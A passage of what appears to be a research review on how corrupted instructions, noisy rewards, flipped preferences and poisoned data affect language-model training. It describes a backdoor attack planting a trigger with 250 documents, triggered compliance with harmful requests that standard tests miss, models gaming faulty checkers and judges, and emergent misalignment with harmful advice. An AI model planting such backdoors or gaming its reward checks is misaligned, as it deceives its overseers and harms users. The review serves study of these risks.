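Most differences from the clean control are well under one point, and they go in both directions. Qwen 7B gained 0.6 points on BBH when 75% of its training instructions were corrupted. The largest gain, 3.2 points for Llama 8B on BBH, appears at 25% and 100% corruption but not in between, so it looks like chance variation between runs. The paper reports standard deviations over three runs, but many are 0.0 on clean tests, which suggests that the researchers repeated only the test, not the training.

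There is little evidence that corrupted instructions improve accuracy on clean questions, but they do surprisingly little harm. In a separate experiment, Llama 8B did about as well on clean tests after training on instructions whose words were in completely random order as it did after training on intact ones. Alajrami and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer the task from the rest of the example.

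Scores on corrupted test questions measure resistance to noise. On MMLU with every test instruction corrupted, Llama 70B scored 71.4 after clean training and 72.8 after fully corrupted training. Part of this 1.4-point gain isn't resistance, because the model also scored 0.5 points higher on clean questions after corrupted training. Corrupting the test lowered the score by 6.7 points after clean training and by 5.8 after corrupted training, so corrupted training reduced the loss by less than a seventh. Qwen 72B gained at most 0.2 points on the same test.

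Qwen 7B seems to have gained more on BBH. With every test instruction corrupted, it scored 50.6 after clean training and 54.8 after training with half the instructions corrupted. But it had scored 54.9 before any fine-tuning. The corrupted instructions prevented a loss that clean fine-tuning caused, but they didn't make the model more resistant than it was before fine-tuning.

The GSM8K scores on corrupted questions are unreliable. Qwen 7B scored about 80% on the clean test, about 12.6% when a quarter of the test instructions were corrupted, and about 44.6% when all of them were. More corruption is unlikely to make the questions easier. One possible explanation is that the scoring program marked every clean question in a mixed test wrong. The model would then have solved about half of the corrupted quarter, which is close to its 44.6% when every question was corrupted.

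### Truthfulness and toxicity

Alajrami and colleagues also tested truthfulness and toxicity. They fine-tuned Llama 8B on the Dolly dataset with a quarter of the words in every instruction shuffled. Compared with clean training, the share of truthful and informative answers rose from 32.8% to 36.2%, and the share of toxic replies to prompts that invite them fell from 87.4% to 84.0%.

On a second dataset, GPT4-Alpaca, shuffling lowered truthfulness at three of four intensities and reduced toxic replies by only about one point. Differences this small could come from the random seed, given how much harmfulness varied between seeds in Fraser and colleagues' experiments. The choice of clean dataset mattered far more than shuffling, since truthfulness was 60.2% after clean training on GPT4-Alpaca, 27 points higher than after clean training on Dolly.

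Further training with NEFTune improved a chat model's win rate, but Jain and colleagues warn that it may also have weakened the model's safety. They did not rigorously test whether NEFTune affects refusals or toxicity.

### Training on corrupted contexts

The clearest gain in resistance to corrupted input comes from a very small model. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained a network with 4 million weights to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. They then fine-tuned it on sequences in which zeros replaced a fixed share of the numbers, with the correct numbers as targets. They measured resistance as the share of corrupted numbers at which accuracy drops to 50%.

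Before this fine-tuning, the model tolerated 40% corruption. After training at 50% corruption, it tolerated 90%, and its accuracy on clean sequences fell only from 0.999 to 0.997. Training at 70% lowered clean accuracy to 0.922 and training at 90% lowered it to 0.600, and both improved resistance less than training at 50% did.

These sequences are an unusually favourable case. A few intact numbers are enough to infer a rule such as "add two", so most of a long sequence is redundant. A ten-word instruction is much less redundant. The comparison also lacks a model given the same extra training on clean sequences, but this probably matters little because the original model had already converged.

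Garg and Beck repeated the experiment with Llama-3 8B on ordinary questions. Training on corrupted text generally made the model more resistant to corruption, most clearly when it had to find an answer in a passage. The gains were smaller on science and common-sense questions, and no single level of corruption was best for all tasks. These results are closer to the modest gains from corrupted instructions than to the dramatic result with number sequences.

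Noise resistance is also easy to mismeasure. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) describes an attempt to add it to a finished model by fine-tuning the last four layers on text with character errors. Measured resistance improved, but accuracy on ordinary tasks fell to nearly zero. A model can appear resistant to typos because it gives the same useless answer to a clean question and a misspelt one, so a developer who trains on corrupted prompts also needs to test the model on clean ones.

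## Experiments with noisy rewards and preferences

In supervised fine-tuning, every wrong answer in the dataset pushes the model towards that answer. In reinforcement learning, the model learns only from its own attempts, so an error matters only if it changes which attempts earn a reward. Suppose the company's 10,000 questions are mathematics problems for RLVR, and 100 of the reference answers are wrong. The effect of these errors depends on the answers the model would have given anyway.

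### How errors change the scores in GRPO

GRPO scores each attempt relative to the rest of its group. When all rewards are 0 or 1, the scores depend only on p, the share of attempts that the checker accepts:

$$A_{\text{accepted}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}, \qquad A_{\text{rejected}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

A rare success therefore gets a large score. If the checker accepts one attempt in 16, that attempt scores +3.9 and each of the others scores −0.26.

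In this example, a model makes eight attempts at a problem whose answer is 1/2. The table shows how two kinds of error change the attempts' scores.

| Final answer | Attempts | No error | Checker rejects "0.5" | Reference is "1/4" | Reference is "7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1/2" | 4 | +0.77 | +1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| "0.5" | 1 | +0.77 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |
| "1/4" | 2 | −1.29 | −1.00 | +1.73 | 0 |
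| "2" | 1 | −1.29 | −1.00 | −0.58 | 0 |

Training with the faulty checker still makes the model prefer "1/2" to "1/4", but it also makes decimal answers less likely. If the reference is wrongly given as "1/4", the model learns that mistake. If it is wrongly given as "7", no attempt matches it, so all eight rewards are zero and there is no gradient to learn from.

If a coin flip decides each reward, every attempt scores zero on average, whatever its answer. In any single group, some attempts still score above zero and others below, so training changes the weights, but in a direction unrelated to correctness.

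### Wrong answers that the model does and doesn't produce

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, call a wrong reference answer active if the model has some chance of producing it and inactive if it has none. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 mathematics problems and corrupted between 10% and 90% of the reference answers. They used strings the model was unlikely to write as inactive noise, and wrong answers from the model's own attempts during training as active noise.

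The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests and on three tests of science and general knowledge. Before training, the model averaged 24.8 on the mathematics tests and 27.7 on the other three.

| Wrong reference answers | Mathematics, inactive | Mathematics, active | Other tests, inactive | Other tests, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
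| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

Inactive noise mostly reduces the number of useful problems. At 90% noise, only 80 problems had a usable reference answer, but the model still gained 11 points in mathematics. Active noise at the same rate left the model worse than before training. Between 30% and 70%, scores under the two kinds of noise differ by less than two points in mathematics, though by more on the other tests. The large gap at 10% is less certain than it looks, because nearly half of it comes from two competitions with only 30 problems each.

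Correctly labelled problems also protect mislabelled ones, as they do in supervised training. With half the reference answers wrong, the model's most common answer became right for over 60% of the problems early in training, on mislabelled problems as well as clean ones. Later the mislabelled problems fell behind. Yang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the right answers keep gaining ground while the noise rate is below

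$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

where G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the scores on clean and mislabelled problems, and γ measures how much a step on a clean problem also raises the right answer to a mislabelled one. If the scores are equally large and γ is 0.5, the limit is 33%. If γ is 0.1, it is only 9%.

This early phase suggests replacing a reference answer when the model steadily converges on a different one. At a 50% noise rate, this raised the mathematics average from 36.1 to 44.9 with inactive noise and from 35.5 to 41.9 with active noise. A standard remedy from supervised learning, training only on the examples with the smallest loss, lowered the active-noise average to 18.1. In RLVR, a small loss often means that the model's attempts were all right or all wrong, so the model learns little from such examples.

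### Checkers that make mistakes

A checker can also err at random. If it accepts wrong attempts at a rate ρ⁺ and rejects right ones at a rate ρ⁻, right attempts earn 1 − ρ⁻ on average and wrong ones ρ⁺. The difference is

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

With error rates of 5% and 15%, J is 0.8, and the model learns from a signal about 80% as strong, though the exact factor differs because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If both rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor as for flipped yes-or-no labels. Gupta and Joshi report that, in theory, the model learns more slowly when J is positive, drifts aimlessly when J is zero, and collapses when J is negative.

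Several experiments in their survey roughly fit this. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes J equal to 0.2, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It reached 75.9% without noise and learned nothing with 50% flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flips, where J is still 0.4. The direction of the errors also matters. In code-generation experiments by Rad and colleagues with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, compared with 20.8 without noise.

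The effect also depends on how the flips are distributed. When Plesner and colleagues flipped the rewards of whole groups of attempts, at rates up to 15%, the best reward stayed within 2 points of the clean run. Flipping the rewards of 10% of individual attempts lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. The way GRPO scores attempts may explain the difference. If all eight attempts at a problem are correct, flipping the whole group leaves eight equal rewards and no gradient, while flipping one reward gives that correct attempt a score of −2.6.

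*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* argues that independent flips are a poor model of real checkers, since a rule-based checker always gives the same verdict on the same answer. Consistent errors can be far more damaging. Egashira and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi also review, used arithmetic tasks and a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% after clean training. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

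Language models used as judges have weaknesses of this kind even when no one has planted them. In one run described in the survey, the judge tended to approve answers with a stock opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs shrank to the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs with different random seeds collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

### Why coin-flip rewards can raise scores

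Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that coin-flip rewards can improve a model's accuracy, even though their J is zero and they should only make the model drift. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and gave each attempt a reward of 1 with probability one half. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. Other probabilities between 0.001 and 0.7 gave gains of 15 to 20 points, but the same method usually failed to help Llama and OLMo models.

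Much of the gain came from a habit the model already had. Before training, 65% of its answers contained Python code, although it could not run code. These answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the rest. After training on coin flips, about 96% of answers contained code. Shao and colleagues also raised accuracy by 15 points without training, by making every answer begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python.

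This casts doubt on the starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat what a better prompt achieves without training. By that standard, the coin-flip rewards added about 6 points to the score from the Python sentence alone. Even so, meaningless rewards strengthened a useful behaviour, and researchers have proposed three main explanations.

**Clipping.** GRPO often takes several training steps on one batch of attempts, and it limits how far each token's probability can move in that time. For each token it maximises

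$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-c,\, 1+c)\,A\big)$$

where A is the attempt's score, ρ is the token's new probability divided by its old one, and c is usually 0.2. Once ρ passes the limit in the direction that A favours, the push stops. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the upper limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, but the lower limit is 0.72. Downward pushes on this token can therefore run into the limit while upward ones can't, so random rewards tend to make likely tokens likelier. The revised version of Shao and colleagues' paper, from February 2026, names this bias as the explanation. In their experiments, the rise in code and accuracy did not reappear when they switched clipping off, although unclipped runs with other seeds sometimes improved and sometimes got worse.

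*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment and got nearly the opposite result. Runs without clipping often improved, and runs with clipping could decline. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. The paper also calculates that the unclipped part of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. That calculation isn't decisive, because the larger part is random and mostly cancels. If the correction always pointed the same way, its total effect would match that of the larger part after about 17², or roughly 300, independent steps of equal size. The unclipped runs that improved are stronger evidence against clipping as the main cause.

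**Test contamination.** Qwen2.5-Math may have seen the test questions during pretraining, in which case training on random rewards could simply bring out memorised answers. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, when given the first part of a MATH-500 question, Qwen2.5-Math could complete the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Shao and colleagues' results also fit this explanation. On the 2024 AIME competition, coin-flip rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points. On the 2025 edition, which appeared after the models' training data ended, every reward except the correct one changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

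Contamination can't be the whole explanation, because *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found gains on newly generated arithmetic problems. The paper used OLMo-2, whose developers have released versions saved throughout pretraining.

Chen and colleagues argue that models that are stronger before training benefit more from coin-flip rewards. A version of Llama distilled from a reasoning model improved with these rewards, while the small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve in the same way. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also stopped improving when the training problems were harder.

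Their theory for this is less convincing than the experiments. They calculate that if n of G attempts are right, coin-flip rewards destroy n(G − n)/G of the useful signal on average. This loss shrinks as n rises above half of G. But it equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, so the formula shows only that a strong model has little signal to lose, and doesn't show that coin-flip rewards will improve it. The formula also gives the same loss, 1.75, for a model that gets 2 of 16 attempts right as for one that gets 14 right.

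Mao and colleagues separated the effect of the model's state from the effect of the quality of the attempts it was trained on. They took one version of OLMo-2 from the end of ordinary pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, when the developers had begun adding selected high-quality data. Each version wrote a set of attempts, and the researchers trained both versions on both sets with identical coin flips.

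| Version that wrote the attempts | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain over 16 runs | Highest final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The later version gained more from the same data, so the number of correct attempts that happened to be rewarded can't explain the difference. The problems themselves hardly seem to matter either. Mao and colleagues replaced each question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, and accuracy in the best of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never exceeded 23%.

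The best runs overstate the typical gain. Picking the best of 16 or 32 runs requires a test with correct answers, which supplies the information the rewards lacked. In the most extreme case, one run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Coin-flip rewards seem to move the model in a random walk, and some models need only a small change to answer much better. This account fits the evidence better than clipping or contamination alone, but it doesn't yet explain why the average gain is positive.

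If almost any reward raises a Qwen model's score, a developer who experiments on that model could wrongly conclude that noisy data is harmless.

### How much harm wrong reference answers do

Shao and colleagues also trained the same model to reproduce wrong answers. They labelled each problem with the model's most common answer, kept only the problems where that label was wrong, and rewarded attempts that matched it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 24.1 points, only 5 fewer than with correct answers.

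*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* rechecked those supposedly wrong answers and removed 16.4% of them because they were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the original checker had marked an equivalent expression as wrong. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC, another competition, than a model trained on clean data. It also did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

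The correction widens the gap on MATH-500 from 5 points to 9, a substantial loss but a modest one for a dataset with no right answers. The starting score is again part of the dispute. In the paper's tests, the model trained on wrong answers did about as well as the untrained model on MATH-500 when each had one attempt per problem. When each had several attempts, the trained model scored up to 6.1 points lower across the tests, so the training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve.

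These wrong answers were a strong form of active noise because they came from the model's own mistakes. During training, the model received 149% more reward on them than another copy received on the correct answers. Training therefore put little pressure on it to find other solutions, and its answers became shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME compared with 1,343 after clean training.

Random reference answers did even more damage. When the paper used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model. This is surprising because a model rarely produces a particular random number, so most of the noise should have no effect. The damage may come from the size of the scores. The paper used groups of 16 attempts, and when only one attempt in a group matched the random number, it scored +3.9. Such rewards are rare, but each one pushes the model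 strongly towards an arbitrary guess. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing strings that the model was very unlikely to write.

Smaller shares of wrong answers did less harm. The loss grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the reference answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all were. Changes to the algorithm didn't help much. With half the answers wrong, five variants of GRPO all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training, including one that received the true noise rate and corrected the rewards for it. Such a correction assumes that errors strike at random, whereas a wrong reference answer affects every attempt at the same problem. (The paper found losses of a similar size from real annotation errors in a dataset of database queries.)

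Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, reached a more optimistic conclusion for some models. They trained Qwen and Llama models on up to 2,048 problems and replaced some reference answers with the model's most common wrong answer in 96 attempts. With up to 30% of the answers corrupted, most models did nearly as well as with clean data. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% corrupted. Llama models, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, did worse once 50% of the answers were corrupted.

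The results conflict less than the conclusions suggest, because the studies differ in several ways:

- **The standard for success.** Rahman and colleagues ask whether a model still improves, while *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* asks how far it falls short of a clean control. A model that gains 25 points instead of 30 passes one test and fails the other.
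- **The wrong answers.** Rahman and colleagues describe no recheck like the one that removed 16.4% of Shao and colleagues' labels. If the same share of their wrong answers was right, a stated rate of 70% was really about 59%.
- **The models and problems.** Most of their experiments used models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights, and they kept only problems that the model solved in 1 to 15 of 16 attempts. A right answer was therefore always within reach.

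Another of their findings helps to explain the high tolerance. Training on eight problems raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 by about 30 points, nearly as much as training on 2,048. When 70% of 2,048 reference answers are wrong, more than 600 correct ones remain, far more than the eight that produced most of that gain.

The Llama models, by contrast, earned almost the same rewards during training at every noise rate, so they fitted the wrong answers about as easily as the right ones. Their reasoning also supported their final answers less often. Rahman and colleagues tested whether this explained the difference by giving a small Llama model further pretraining on mathematics and then supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Afterwards it improved even with 70% of the reference answers corrupted. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone helped much less. How much noise a model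 tolerates in RLVR therefore depends heavily on its earlier training.

None of these experiments tested a noise rate as low as the company's 1%. If the loss is proportional to the noise rate, the 1.5-point loss at 10% implies a loss of about 0.15 points at 1%, which is too small to detect with a few runs. This assumes that the 100 wrong references are scattered. If they all came from one faulty rule, such as rounding every answer down, the model could learn that rule.

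### Flipped preferences

Preference training has its own version of the flipped-label calculation. Both a reward model and DPO learn from a margin Δ between the preferred reply and the rejected one. In a reward model, Δ is the difference between the two replies' scores. In DPO it is

$$\Delta = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \ln\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right]$$

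where y_w is the preferred reply, y_l is the rejected one, π gives a reply's probability under the model in training, π_ref gives it under the original model, and β is a constant, often about 0.1. The loss for one comparison is −ln σ(Δ), where σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)) is the predicted probability that people prefer y_w. If annotators flip each comparison with probability e, the average loss becomes

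$$L = -(1-e)\ln\sigma(\Delta) - e\ln\sigma(-\Delta)$$

When everyone would prefer the same reply, training on clean data pushes the margin Δ up without limit. If a fraction e of the preference labels are flipped, the loss is instead lowest at Δ = ln((1 − e)/e).

| Flip rate | Best margin | Predicted probability of the better reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.6 | 99% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 90% |
| 30% | 0.85 | 70% |
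| 40% | 0.41 | 60% |
| 50% | 0 | 50% |

The better reply keeps the higher score at any rate of flipped labels below 50%, but the margin shrinks as the rate rises. At a 1% flip rate, the margin's limit is 4.6, which is so high that a short DPO run may never reach it. With β at 0.1, reaching it requires the probability of the better reply, relative to the worse one, to grow by a factor of e⁴⁶. Near 50%, the margin is easily lost, and raising the flip rate from 30% to 40% halves it.

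The balance between right and flipped comparisons also changes during training. At a margin of zero, both push the model equally hard in opposite directions. At a margin of 2.2, a right comparison pushes with a strength of 0.1 and a flipped one with 0.9. Errors therefore push hardest once the model has learned the truth, as in supervised fine-tuning.

A developer who knows the flip rate can correct for it. If ℓ(Δ) is the ordinary loss, the corrected loss

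$$\frac{(1-e)\,\ell(\Delta) - e\,\ell(-\Delta)}{1-2e}$$

has the same average on flipped data as ℓ(Δ) has on clean data. At a flip rate of 40%, however, the division by 0.2 makes random fluctuations five times as large. The correction also fails if some kinds of comparison attract more errors than others, as the similar correction for RLVR did.

Experiments show that flipped preferences can do more harm than the unchanged ranking suggests. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) added controlled noise to preferences for summaries and dialogue. Raising the noise rate by 10 percentage points could lower the trained model's win rate by as much as 30 points. In RLVR, 10% wrong reference answers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, though win rates and accuracy scores aren't directly comparable. The theory predicts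 that the same increase in noise matters more when the data is already noisy, so these results don't imply that 1% noise would lower the win rate by 3 points.

A reward model can also turn random errors into consistent ones. Annotators' errors may be unrelated to one another, but a reward model trained on them gives the same text the same wrong score every time. A language model trained against that reward model can then learn to write the replies it overrates. Gupta and Joshi describe researchers who used GRPO to train a model against a reward model that scored individual reasoning steps. When the researchers rephrased the trained model's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of what the model had learned was a style that happened to score well.

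## Small numbers of consistent examples that change a model broadly

If the company's 100 wrong answers share a pattern, their effects on the assistant add up instead of cancelling out. How much the assistant changes depends on the pattern and on whether the other 9,900 examples contradict it.

### A trigger planted by 250 documents

The smallest amounts of data that change a model's behaviour come from deliberate attacks. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model that learns this pattern writes gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise.

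Researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, using three seeds per condition, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text to plant a backdoor. With 250 documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The attack failed with 100 documents.

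Ru and colleagues also put random tokens into pretraining text, and these did almost no harm at a rate of 5%. Poisoning differs because every poisoned document has the same trigger followed by gibberish, even though the gibberish itself is random. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so the noise rate among documents that do is 100%, and adding more clean text doesn't lower it.

Souly and colleagues found the same result in fine-tuning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and refuse those that didn't. They varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, but the attack's success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. Without the trigger, the models kept refusing and did about as well as before on standard tests, so ordinary testing would have missed the harmful behaviour. In an earlier study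 they cite, 100 poisoned examples, the same number as the company's wrong answers, were enough to make a smaller model treat chosen phrases as negative.

Accidental errors rarely share a trigger that is absent from the rest of the data, so these numbers don't apply directly to the company's case. The planted behaviours were also simple. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language to German. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in pretraining survive realistic later training.

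Even without a trigger, a handful of harmful examples can weaken a model's refusals.

### Emergent misalignment and its controls

A backdoored model does what its poisoned examples demonstrate, but in emergent misalignment a model also does things its training data never showed. Betley and colleagues discovered this in early 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

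The size of the effect depends on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the misalignment rate was 20% on eight questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Two control datasets help identify the cause of the misalignment. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Neither made the model misaligned on the original tests. The second control suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough, and that it matters whether the assistant appears to be harming an unsuspecting user.

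Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, extended the result to wrong advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 questions per subject, with answers that were correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong. Every set of wrong answers caused misalignment and no set of correct answers did, so fine-tuning on the subject alone can't explain it. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

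### Odd data and ordinary data

Harmless examples can also change a model broadly. Bostock (2025), in *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano on 200 correct, harmless answers that all mentioned excrement. In one example, the assistant recommends manure to improve a farmer's crop yields. Bostock then asked the model the eight original questions 200 times each. Most answers were fine, but a few were harmful, such as ones that expressed a wish to hack into government systems or advised mixing household cleaning products.

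The experiment first compared this model only with the model before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself could have caused the difference. One of the discoverers of emergent misalignment replied that harmless data can produce 1–2% misaligned answers on these tests. Bostock then added a control model trained on normal answers to the same questions. It gave fewer harmful answers than the model trained on odd data, so the odd data had an effect beyond that of ordinary fine-tuning.

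The control is imperfect because training started at a loss of about 6 on the odd answers and about 3 on the normal ones, and both ended near 1. The odd answers therefore had to move the model further, and that distance may matter more than their subject. But distance is probably not the whole explanation. One reader rewrote the answers in mystical language ("the farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth"), and these versions caused less misalignment even though their loss started higher, at about 7.

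Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and found that 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned, compared with 5.9% after training on 5,000 statements of unpopular taste in art, music and similar subjects. They report no control with ordinary data, so part of both figures may come from fine-tuning in general. The choice of judge matters about as much. When a newer model scored the same answers, the rate for the art and music dataset rose from 3.7% to 8.0%. For a model trained on bad legal advice, the rate was 27% or 42%, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned.

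*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter definition. The increase must come from fine-tuning, appear in both prompts and content outside the training subject, and not merely reflect a loss of ability. Few of the rates in this section meet all these conditions.

### Why a narrow flaw might spread

**Personas.** Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns many characters from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their account, fine-tuning on harmful answers makes such a character more active because this is an easy way to fit those answers, and the model's other answers change as a result. To test this, they separated GPT-4o's internal activity into features and found one that responds strongly to quotes from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned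 models, which is good evidence that the feature helps to produce the behaviour.

Cundy (2025), in *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?*, suggests that LoRA has too little capacity to learn a new skill and so changes the model's whole character. Cundy tested 18 ranks from 2 to 512, and misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, as this theory predicts. But misalignment rates were only around 2%, most of the effect came from two questions, and some misalignment remained at high ranks. Full fine-tuning also causes emergent misalignment, so limited capacity can't be the only cause.

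**Forgetting.** *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that the effect may be hard to separate from catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites earlier training, in this case safety training. Consistent with this, Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that were better aligned at the start deteriorated more. However, Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as the safety-trained version, and training the control models on correct answers should have caused forgetting too.

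The persona account fits the controls best, and a commenter on Bostock's post describes a version of it that we can put into numbers. Treat fine-tuning as evidence about which character is writing:

$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{data})}{P(\text{helpful} \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \times \prod_i \frac{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{malicious})}{P(\text{answer}_i \mid \text{helpful})}$$

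Suppose the odds that a model is playing a malicious character rather than a helpful one start at one in a million, and the malicious character is twice as likely to give each harmful answer. Twenty such answers multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes the two characters equally likely. But if the helpful character is twice as likely to give each correct answer, 20 correct answers undo the change. Unrelated slips by tired annotators would barely change the odds, because a malicious character is not much more likely to make them than a careless one.

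Gradient descent doesn't literally do this calculation. But the calculation suggests that clean data should counteract emergent misalignment, although it doesn't counteract a backdoor.

### How many harmful answers it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed correct and wrong answers in datasets of 6,000 examples. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but only when 75% of the code was insecure. At 5%, or 300 wrong answers, they measured no misalignment, although the persona feature was already more active. They warn that 25% isn't a lower bound, since other research has changed models' behaviour with much smaller shares.

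The same number of harmful answers can be enough if the data contains no correct ones. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned OLMo 3, a model with 7 billion weights, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions became misaligned. Fine-tuning on a random 5% of the examples (295) did slightly more damage than using the full set. Fine-tuning on 1% (59) had little effect unless the researchers picked the most influential examples and repeated them many times.

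About 300 harmful examples misaligned one model when used alone but had no measurable effect on another when mixed with 5,700 correct ones. The comparison is rough because the models, subjects and judges differed, but the persona calculation predicts this difference.

Which examples are used also matters. Paulo and colleagues estimated each example's influence by comparing its gradient with the gradient of misaligned answers. Removing the most influential fifth of the data lowered the misalignment rate from 45% to 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. They trained 12 models per condition, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance. The most influential examples differed between models, which makes it harder to predict the effect of a given set of 100 errors.

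Training length also matters. In Schreiber and Goldstein's runs of about 40 steps, models had learned on average 93% of the insecure-code task before misalignment appeared. Stopping early often avoided the misalignment.

Mixing in clean data may hide misalignment instead of removing it. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, under 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, the rate was 22% with 20% insecure code and 25% with 90%. Some misalignment appeared under this prompt with only 5% insecure code.

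A dataset of recipes gave a similar result. Fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient made up 20% of the examples, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The model had apparently learned a different character for each context. GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control also became misaligned when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

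These results matter for the company if its 100 wrong answers all recommend overdoses. The assistant would probably look normal on general questions, so the company should also test it on medical questions and on unrelated questions phrased like the medical ones in the dataset.

### A disputed threshold of 10%

In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples about code, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% wrong answers. They conclude that 10% wrong answers cause a dramatic drop in performance and safety, but in their results section they call the effects of 10–25% wrong answers insignificant.

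The detailed results support the second statement. This table gives the share of answers to general questions that the judge rated as evil:

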